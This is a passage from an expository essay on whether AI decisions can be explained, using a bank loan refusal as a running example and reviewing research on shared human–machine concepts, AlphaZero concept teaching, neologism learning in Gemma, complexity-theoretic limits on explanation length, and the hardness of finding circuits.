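A good user model doesn't make an explanation faithful either. If the bank's model represents the applicant as worried about debt, it can give debt as the reason for the refusal, and the applicant may accept this even if debt did not affect the decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, and they recommend methods that inspect the internals directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. The model would then have to keep any made-up explanations consistent with what the researchers could see.

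### When the user model is wrong or slow to build

Truong and colleagues could fairly reply that a user model is uncertain and takes time to build. Their paper refers to a known problem, that AI experts' technical knowledge keeps them from seeing what other people do and don't know. The participants who expected an AI system to classify as they did made a related mistake. An engineer who assumes others know what she knows will fill the top of her list with concepts that only engineers have.

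The explainer may not learn quickly from the listener's reactions, either. In Robrecht and colleagues' data from real users of their earlier program, people who rated themselves as more expert gave more positive feedback, but expertise did not correlate with negative feedback. So the explainer can infer little from a puzzled look about what the listener knows. Language models have the same evidence, and Robrecht and colleagues found a lack of research on how these models decide which type of explanation suits a particular user.

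The engineer can search faster by first asking the applicant about topics. Suppose her 299 concepts fall into ten topics of about 30 each, and eight of the ten shared concepts belong to one topic, say household finance. If she doesn't know which topic it is and asks about them one at a time, she needs 5.4 questions on average to identify it, and then 3.4 attempts to find a shared concept within it. That makes about nine steps, compared with 27 for a blind search, even if each question takes as long as an attempt.

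The calculation assumes that the applicant answers accurately and that knowledge comes in clusters. If the shared concepts were spread evenly over the ten topics, the questions would not help. Clustering makes a failed attempt more discouraging, but it also makes a well-chosen question informative. Some of the answers may take no extra time, because the bank already has the applicant's occupation on file and knows whether they have a mortgage.

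A wrong user model does more damage. If the engineer's list contains none of the shared concepts and she gives up after 19 failures, she is certain to fail, whereas a blind search would have succeeded about half the time. If she instead works through the whole list before trying anything else, she needs 54.5 attempts on average, twice as many as with no list. So if a list has either eight shared concepts or none, she should use it only when the chance that it has none is below about 47%.

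She doesn't have to try the whole list before giving up on it, though, because each failure is evidence against the list. Suppose she is initially 90% sure that the list contains eight shared concepts, and thinks that otherwise it contains none. After ten failures, her confidence has dropped to 16%. After twelve, a concept from outside the list is a better choice, so she abandons a bad list after twelve attempts instead of thirty. Averaged over good and bad lists, her search takes about seven attempts.

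So uncertainty about the listener lengthens the search but doesn't make it blind. The limit that Truong and colleagues derive from random order applies only as long as explainers can't predict, much better than chance, which concepts a listener has. However, a user model only reorders the search, so it can't help the engineer if the applicant has no concept that leads to the reason for the refusal.

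## How much AI systems and people share, and whether the overlap can grow

Even with a good user model, explanation depends on how much an AI system and its users have in common. Truong and colleagues' claim that greater expertise makes explanation harder holds only if this overlap grows more slowly than the explainer's knowledge. The table shows how much difference that makes.

| Concepts the explainer holds | Concepts shared | Average search |
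|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 27 draws |
| 30,000 | 10 | 2,727 draws |
| 30,000 | 100 | 297 draws |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 draws |

In the third row, the overlap grows tenfold while the explainer's knowledge grows a hundredfold, and the search still becomes 11 times longer. How fast real overlaps grow can't be derived from the formula and has to be measured.

### Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

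Nobody seems to have counted the concepts that a large AI system shares with a person. Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of how similarly two neural networks represent the same inputs.

They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may describe a loan file with 1,000 numbers and another with 4,000. Instead, they compare how each network relates the files to one another. Take n files, and for each file i let $A_i$ be the list of its k nearest neighbours in the first network and $B_i$ the same list for the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists:

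$$\frac{\lvert A_1\cap B_1\rvert + \lvert A_2\cap B_2\rvert + \dots + \lvert A_n\cap B_n\rvert}{nk}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 files and each has ten neighbours in each network. If the two networks agree on four of those ten for the average file, they score 0.4. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Other measures use all the pairs of inputs. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tabulates how different every pair is in each network and then compares the two tables.

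In 2024, Huh and colleagues used scores like these to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If this were true of people as well, the overlap might grow without deliberate effort.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. When the number of inputs is limited, many similarity scores rise with network width, even between unrelated networks. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks give 576 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high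 by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. They repeated this many times to find a cut-off c that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, and rescaled an observed score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if it fell below the cut-off. A raw score of 0.40 with a cut-off of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared in measures that use all the pairs. The networks still had similar sets of neighbours for each input, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

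*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that both networks have. By this measure, more capable models did agree more, even after the same correction. When the distances also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The stricter settings are very demanding, though. If two networks differ by 10% on a distance, the match counts for about 0.91 in the most tolerant setting and less than 0.0001 in the next.

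The result therefore depends on what counts as the same, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about the whole debate. Under a measure that ignores every reversible linear change to the activations, any two networks at least as wide as the number of inputs will typically count as the same, so their "convergence" is trivial. If the measure requires identical distances between activations, networks of different designs generally won't match.

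The tolerant standard seems more relevant to explanation, since the links in a knowledge network have no lengths. But these studies compare models with other models, which could all converge on something that no person has. They also compare which inputs the models treat as similar, not the concepts behind the similarity. A loan officer and a model might both treat two applications as similar, the officer because both applicants are self-employed and the model because of their postcodes.

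Researchers could run the same test on people. Loan officers would pick the five most similar files for each of 50 applications, and researchers would compare their choices with a network's. The two would agree about 10% of the time by chance, so a higher score would be evidence of overlap. Repeating the test with more capable networks would show whether the overlap was growing.

### What AlphaZero shares with chess players

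Chess offers more direct evidence. People have named its concepts, and AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, can't have copied them from people because it learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for these concepts in the program's network and found many strong correspondences. None of the concepts was in the network before training, so the overlap grew as the program improved.

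This contradicts the idea that greater expertise leaves the overlap unchanged, at least while a system is catching up with people. The pattern may change once the system surpasses them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the view that larger models will close the gap between human and machine concepts. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but expect superhuman machines to widen it, because people don't yet know how to do what such machines do.

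By that argument, a superhuman system probably has concepts that people lack, but people might still be able to learn them. Three of DeepMind's own studies provide evidence on whether they can.

### Finding concepts that people might not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

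Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line of play it preferred and compared it with inferior lines from the same tree. They then looked for a direction v that uses few of the activation's numbers and on which the preferred line scores at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

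Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the inferior line. A vector of zeros also meets these conditions, so it has to be excluded. The direction represents something the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

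To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating system, so the stronger would score about 61% of the points against the weaker.

Schut and colleagues next tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI system. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set of examples could replace between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But they discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts at this stage.

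Finally, they tested each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its direction twice, once from the patterns that human games produce in AlphaZero's network and once from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. A concept passed if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was closer no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

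Taken as a whole, AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games seem to differ only slightly. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, activations varied along 8,269 independent dimensions for positions from its own games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games, about 5% fewer. Schut and colleagues treat these figures as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. But both figures measure how AlphaZero's network responds to positions, not which concepts the grandmasters had, so 95% is not an estimate of the overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and theirs.

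### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions of some kind. Each received puzzles based on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and first tried to solve them unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

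| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 new ones (47%) afterward. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough to justify giving up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and solved two of the four new ones afterward.

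The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't have a standard error much below 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of learning, but a few harder puzzles in the last round could have erased most of the gain.

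The grandmasters also had no control group. The AI students' results were compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, went further in its abstract, describing AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the published version no longer contains this claim, which the experiment couldn't have supported because the filters had already discarded most of the concepts.

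Teaching by example transfers much of the search to the explainee. Truong and colleagues' explainer has to guess which of its concepts the explainee knows. Here, the grandmasters studied examples and worked out for themselves how the ideas connected to what they knew, which is easier for them because they can consult their own knowledge directly. This requires skill at spotting patterns and time to study, and a loan applicant may have neither.

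It also produced no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues could describe their concepts only roughly, and they admit it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters may have gained a skill they could pass on only by showing someone else the same examples.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose making up new words for such concepts. They argue that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, and that using a human word for a machine's concept hides the difference. If the bank's engineer labels a pattern "financial strain", she may assume it means what bankers mean by the phrase. A made-up word would remind her to check. It would also be short enough to reuse and combine with other words, as people do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

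The researchers tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaved as before whenever the word was absent. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would give a 69% chance. With a new word for "diverse" in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

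In these tests, a person taught a concept to a machine. Explanation requires the machine to teach a person, and the paper has one small example of this. The researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma produced effusive text that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it rated its answers 3.2 and sometimes refused to answer, even when the request was for a tiramisu recipe. This shows a reader that Gemma rates refusals low.

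*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved a small version of Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The model could also describe what a new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check these descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word. Long descriptions, which a larger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved the model 83% of the way on average.

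Ordinary English did nearly as well, which is encouraging for explanation but weakens the claim that existing words aren't enough. A small outside test supports the same conclusion. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught another model, Mistral 7B, one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word and plain instructions both achieved about 95%. For child-friendly answers, plain instructions achieved 86% and the new word 69%, which fell to 23% when the prompt contained both new words.

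However, people already have words for brevity and for talking to children, so new words had little to add. One of the concepts that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues included has no ordinary name. It covers answers that a stronger model would consider more probable. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that gave examples instead. The word also combined better with other new words than in the outside test, perhaps because the researchers trained the words together.

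They also found a kind of false overlap. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from 43 sentences to 16 on average and had a similar effect on a different Google model. People know the word "lack", but not with this meaning. In Truong and colleagues' model, communication is perfect, so recognising a concept is enough. In practice, an applicant might recognise a word in the bank's explanation that the system uses with a different meaning, and the mismatch would go unnoticed.

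None of these experiments tested whether a person can learn a machine's concept from a new word. A name alone doesn't enlarge the overlap, because people still have to learn what it refers to. The grandmasters did some of that learning without names. Researchers could next give names for the concepts to half of a larger group and test whether that half learns faster or can teach the concepts to others.

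### When each explanation adds to the overlap

Truong and colleagues treat knowledge networks as static and leave their growth to future research. But in their model, a successful explanation adds the target concept to the explainee's network, so the overlap must grow.

Suppose the engineer holds 300 concepts, shares ten with a doctor who uses her system every day, and has to explain a new concept each week. If every explanation succeeds and adds one shared concept, the first explanation takes 27 draws on average, the eleventh takes 14 and the thirty-first takes seven. The first thirty take about 405 draws, compared with 818 if the overlap never grew.

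The engineer also remembers what worked. If the doctor once recognised a comparison with second opinions, the engineer can start there next time. In a complete graph, that concept links directly to every other target, and the explainee accepts any path. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that every explanation after the first would take a single draw, so the engineer would search only once for each listener.

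That is too optimistic, because a comparison that explains one thing well may be useless for another. But suppose that each concept the engineer knows she shares with the doctor has an independent 10% chance of being a good starting point for a new target. Once she knows of twenty, the chance that at least one will work is 88%. It is reasonable to assume static networks for an applicant who deals with the bank once, but not for people who work with the same system for years.

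Growth in the overlap can also widen the differences between people. Truong and colleagues describe a "knowledge accumulation advantage" for those who already share a lot with the explainer. If two applicants each allow ten attempts at each explanation, the one who shares 30 of the engineer's 300 concepts will understand about two explanations in three, while the one who shares two will understand about one in fifteen. Each success makes the next more likely, so the gap between them grows.

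The explainer's network may grow as well. If a system has 30,000 concepts and a user shares 1,000 of them, the average search takes 30 draws. If the system then gains 10% more concepts in a year, the user has to share another 100 to keep that average. This means learning about two a week, or fewer if the system picks up concepts the user already has. If the system's concepts double every year, the shared concepts must double too, and in the fourth year the user would need 8,000 new ones, or more than twenty a day. Nobody could keep that up for long, so under rapid growth searches would eventually take longer, unless the system used a user model to guide them.

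### Move 37

The standard example of a machine concept that people can't grasp comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished Lee and the commentators with move 37 and went on to win. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, cite the move as an unintelligible solution that people later called ingenious. They doubt it makes sense to try to make every AI system explainable, and argue that rejecting whatever people can't fully understand would waste much of what AI can do.

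Nine years after the game, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote that nobody had yet understood the general concept behind the move. That is weak evidence that people can't learn the concept. Schut and colleagues needed the internals of AlphaZero, thousands of positions and two rounds of filtering to find concepts they could teach. They didn't try their method on Go. A single move is also a poor teaching example, because a student can't tell which of its features matter.

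There may also be no concept behind the move. Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge from sheer computing power, which can find a good move by checking more continuations than any person could. If AlphaGo's move was good only because thousands of separate lines happened to work out, there would be nothing general to learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give a similar example from language models, where changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response. If a stray word caused the refusal, the applicant could find that out, but she would gain no concept that helped her understand the next decision.

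The chess experiment supports the pessimists better than move 37 does. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, four of the best players in the world still missed 27 of 51 new puzzles, on concepts the researchers had selected for being teachable. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players might have learned more with unlimited time or the chance to play out their own moves against AlphaZero. But a bank customer would have far less time and no comparable training. There may be concepts that an expert can learn in a month but that, for practical purposes, nobody else can learn.

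## Limits from length, computing cost and rival explanations

Whether a bank customer can learn a machine's concept depends on her time and training. Other arguments for a permanent limit would apply however talented the listener was. A faithful explanation might be too long to read, take too much computing to find, or have rivals that fit the model equally well.

### The shortest possible description

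The argument from length relies on Kolmogorov complexity. For a text, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a function f, it is the length K(f) of the shortest program that computes f for every input. One line of code can print "01" a million times, so that text has a low complexity despite its length. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. No method can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is more useful in proofs than in measurements.

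Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. It takes the same loan applications and returns the same kind of output. Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns any g for which

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Any such g must disagree with f on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g and f agreed on every application. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

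This limit on perfect stand-ins is unconditional, and no future technique can get around it. But the theorem doesn't establish how many inputs a simpler stand-in gets wrong, or whether anyone will ever submit them. Suppose an application consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, which allows about 10³⁰ different applications. A model refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income and approves the rest, except that it reverses its decision on 10,000 applications picked at random. Listing those exceptions takes about 880,000 bits. The debt rule alone is far simpler, at perhaps a hundred bits, yet it is wrong on fewer than one in 10²⁶ possible applications.

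Rao also gives a lower bound on the error of a stand-in, but this bound is just the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, it adds nothing to the earlier result that the stand-in is wrong somewhere. For a continuous score, the bound is zero because two different outputs can be as close as you like.

Rao states a stronger theorem about models whose decisions are random. It claims that for almost every such model with n yes-or-no facts as input, any stand-in of up to about $2^n - n$ bits will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because that many bits could list the correct decision for nearly every input. The proof's counting argument does work for shorter stand-ins, up to about 18% of the length of the full list. With 20 facts there are about a million possible applications, and any stand-in shorter than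 roughly 189,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of them. This is a serious limit for random decisions, but a network that predicts repayment well on new applications must have learned patterns from past loans, so its decisions aren't random.

### Why a stand-in may not answer the question

The loan applicant was told that she would have got her loan with 4,000 euros less debt. That explanation is true and useful, but it doesn't meet Rao's definition because it doesn't take in applications and return decisions. The definition also includes things that hardly anyone would call explanations, as Rao's theorem about local explanations shows.

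Suppose the bank's score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two applications, and the engineer will tolerate an error of δ. Within a distance of δ/L from the applicant's file, the score differs from hers by at most δ, so a single number, her own score, approximates the model there to within the tolerated error. That number is a short and faithful explanation, but it gives her no reason for the refusal.

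Rao claims that for a neighbourhood of any radius r, the local explanation needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits. The proof fails when r exceeds δ/L. For larger r, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ small regions, where d is the number of facts in an application, and describes a program that finds the right region and returns "the appropriate constant". The program must either store these constants, in which case its length grows with the number of regions, or compute them from the model, in which case the explanation contains the model.

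With L = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and a radius of 0.5, there are 10 regions for one fact and 10³⁰ for thirty facts. More simply, a large enough neighbourhood covers every possible application, so a local explanation of it is also a global one, and by Rao's own argument global explanations are far longer than this.

A better local explanation is a weighted sum of the thirty facts. If the score is smooth, with a rate of curvature of at most M, this sum stays within $Mr^2/2$ of the true score at distance r from the applicant's file. For M = 1 and the same tolerance, it works up to a distance of about 0.3, six times as far as the single number. It needs only thirty weights, and it shows the applicant which facts pushed her score up. How far it can be trusted depends on how sharply the score curves near her file, which the engineer can test by submitting altered copies.

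For global explanations, Rao derives a length that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Rao cuts the space of applications into a grid and records one score per cell. With thirty facts and a tolerance of 0.05, the grid has at least 10³⁹ cells. This method always works, but a much shorter explanation may exist. For example, a score that adds up thirty weighted facts is perfectly smooth, and thirty weights describe it exactly. Rao offers a matching lower bound for every smooth function, but the proof assumes that a short program can produce only a limited number of different values, and "three times the debt" is a short program that can produce infinitely many. The lower bound does hold for the hardest smooth functions, but nobody has shown that trained networks are among them.

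Rao also has a more hopeful result. Real applications cover only some of the possible combinations of facts, because income, rent and savings tend to move together. If the thirty facts vary in only five independent ways, the exponent is 5 instead of 30, and the grid shrinks to a few million cells. That is still too many to read, but an analyst could look for a formula that summarises them.

### When an explanation has to reproduce the output

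*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* connects the length of an explanation with how well the AI performs. Suppose the AI assigns the correct output y a probability of Q(y|x) when the input is x. Its log-loss is $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, so a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one eighth costs three. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x. Then

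$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \;\ge\; C(y\mid x) + c$$

where c is a fixed negative number. In other words, log-loss and explanation length together can't fall far below the complexity of the correct output.

The proof uses the explanation to build a compressed description of the output. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the AI's probabilities to any precision. Given those probabilities, a standard coding method can identify any output y using about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits, because it gives short codes to likely outputs. The explanation and the code together are then enough to reconstruct y from x. By definition, no such description can be shorter than C(y|x). The small logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

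Suppose a chatbot's correct answer has a complexity of 3,000 bits and the chatbot gives it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 2,480 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 350 characters, or a short paragraph. A program can always print the answer in full, so C(y|x), and with it the bound for a single answer, is never much greater than the length of the answer. Anyone who can read the answer could therefore read an explanation of the minimum length.

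For a yes-or-no decision, the bound rules out practically nothing. One very short program prints "approve" and another prints "refuse", so the complexity of the correct decision is at most a few bits plus a constant. The constant c on the same side of the inequality easily cancels that out. The theorem therefore sets no minimum length for a completely faithful explanation of one loan refusal.

The theorem has more force if the explanation must also cover the model's internal states. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* allows for this by counting those states as part of the output. If the bank's network has a million activations of 16 bits each, the output could have a complexity of millions of bits, in which case so would any completely faithful explanation. But the engineer already has the activations and needs only the few that mattered to the decision.

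Another way to strengthen the result is to ask for one explanation of the whole model, as the regulator does, and apply the inequality to a million applications at once. If the network always makes the same decision on the same file, its log-loss on its own decisions is zero, and a completely faithful explanation must be nearly as long as the shortest program that turns those million files into those million decisions. This is Rao's result in a different form, and it has the same weakness, because it applies only to explanations that get every decision right.

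An explanation has to be long only when the outputs are complex and the AI predicts them much better than chance. If the correct output is a record of 1,000 coin tosses, the best possible AI gives every sequence the same probability, and "all sequences are equally likely" is a complete explanation. The log-loss accounts for all 1,000 bits of the record's complexity. If the correct answer were instead always the same random-looking string and the AI had memorised it, the explanation would have to be long. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness and luck, so some of the complexity in the bank's records doesn't make the explanation longer.

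An appendix to the same work proves that an environment can be arbitrarily complex and still allow an AI with a far shorter, completely faithful explanation to perform almost as well as possible. The construction is artificial, since it slightly alters the probabilities of two complicated outputs, but it shows that the complexity of the world alone doesn't rule out a short explanation of a good model.

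The constant c depends on what the reader already knows. Formally, it includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If that program already contained the bank's network, a complete explanation could be just the network's name. A reader with no background needs every concept in the explanation spelled out. The limit from length therefore also depends on the overlap between explainer and explainee.

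Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* uses it only as a minimum requirement, since people can't understand an explanation they can't finish reading. At an average speed of 238 words a minute, reading the weights of a model with seven billion eight-bit parameters would take about 14 years without sleep. Someone could read the million 16-bit weights of the bank's network in about 35 hours, but would learn almost nothing from them.

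The network may have a shorter complete description that is no more helpful. If the bank trained it on 10,000 past loans, each with thirty facts of eight bits, the data come to about 2.4 million bits. The training program and those data together reproduce the network exactly, in less than a sixth of the 16 million bits its weights take up. But an applicant given both would be no closer to knowing why the bank refused her.

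### Leaving out 98 facts

In an earlier, informal version of the argument, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) also uses a loan as his example. He imagines a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to make the decision. Listing all 100 with the network's weights would be no use to her, so the system names the one or two most important. He considers this explanation inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. He compares explanation to lossless compression. As with the one-page explanations, there are too few short strings to stand for all the long ones. He concludes that some decisions of very advanced AI systems will never have an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

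A particular decision may have a short explanation even though some strings can't be compressed. Whether it does depends partly on what the explanation is supposed to preserve. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 1, and the applicant's debt and missed payments alone give her 2.4. If each of the other 98 facts can lower the score by at most 0.01, together they can lower it only to 1.42, so the bank would have refused her whatever those facts were. An explanation that names only her debt and missed payments loses information about her exact score, but it is completely accurate about why she was refused.

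Yampolskiy considers whether an AI system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the system would no longer be making the best decisions. That loss is real in principle, but its size depends on the task, and he doesn't estimate it.

### The cost of finding a short explanation

Computer scientists call a set of facts like the two above a sufficient reason. If those facts stay the same, so does the decision, whatever the other facts are. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that could change the decision if they were different, like the debt in the 4,000-euro example. Both can be short and exact, but checking every possible set to find them can take too long. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰ sets, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.

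Cleverer methods than checking every set exist, but for many models they offer no guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews the known results. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which people usually consider easy to interpret. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that experts believe is even harder. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network.

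Researchers have tried to make the task easier by asking for facts that settle the decision with, say, 95% probability, but this can make it harder. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has high debt or missed payments. Half of all applicants have high debt and, independently, half have missed payments. One applicant has high debt but no missed payments. The table shows how likely the decision is to stay the same when some of this applicant's facts are fixed and the rest are drawn at random.

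| Facts held fixed | This applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Missed payments | 50% | 75% |
| Missed payments and debt | 100% | 100% |

For this applicant, fixing facts one at a time first lowers the probability and then raises it, so an engineer who adds or drops single facts can stop at a set that still contains a smaller explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another fact never lowers the average probability across applicants. When the average is taken over a fixed set of past applications, the engineer can start with all 100 facts, go through them once, and drop each one that isn't needed to stay above 95%. No remaining fact can then be dropped without falling below that threshold. This method takes a reasonable amount of time even for a neural network, whereas the same task for a single applicant is NP-hard.

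So global explanations can be easier to find than local ones, although in Rao's account the local ones are shorter. But the method is of limited use to the regulator, because it shows which facts largely determine the bank's decisions on past files, but not how the network combines them.

The engineer has a related problem when searching a network for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and attribution graphs are one way of looking for candidates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of this search are intractable for networks built from simple layers of units. Many remain intractable even when features such as the size of the circuit are kept small, and many have no fast method that is guaranteed to come close to the best answer. They also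 found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer quickly.

Some questions about a network are much easier to answer than others. Suppose a network has 10,000 components, and the engineer wants a circuit that gives the right decision on her test files. She lists the components in any order and imagines removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one component must break it. She can find such a point in 14 tests by repeatedly halving the range. She then has a working circuit and knows one component it can't do without. The circuit might still contain thousands of useless components, and finding the smallest working circuit could be infeasible.

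Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as nearly all experts assume, then no fast method solves every instance, but the instances people care about may not be hard. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general. Training may well produce networks whose circuits are easier to find than those in the proofs, but the theorems don't settle this.

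An engineer usually doesn't need the smallest circuit, only one that is small enough to study and passes her tests. The hardness results matter more to the regulator, who needs a guarantee that no circuit uses postcodes.

### Several explanations for one model

Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer might find more than one circuit that explains a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network's behaviour determines a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't give a unique explanation either, because more than one algorithm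 matched the network's internal steps and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

Some rival explanations of this kind are compatible. Suppose three units each add 0.6 to the score when debt is high, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 1. Any two units are enough for a refusal, so there are three smallest circuits, each leaving out a unit that also contributes. The engineer doesn't have to choose between them, because "any two of these three units" describes them all.

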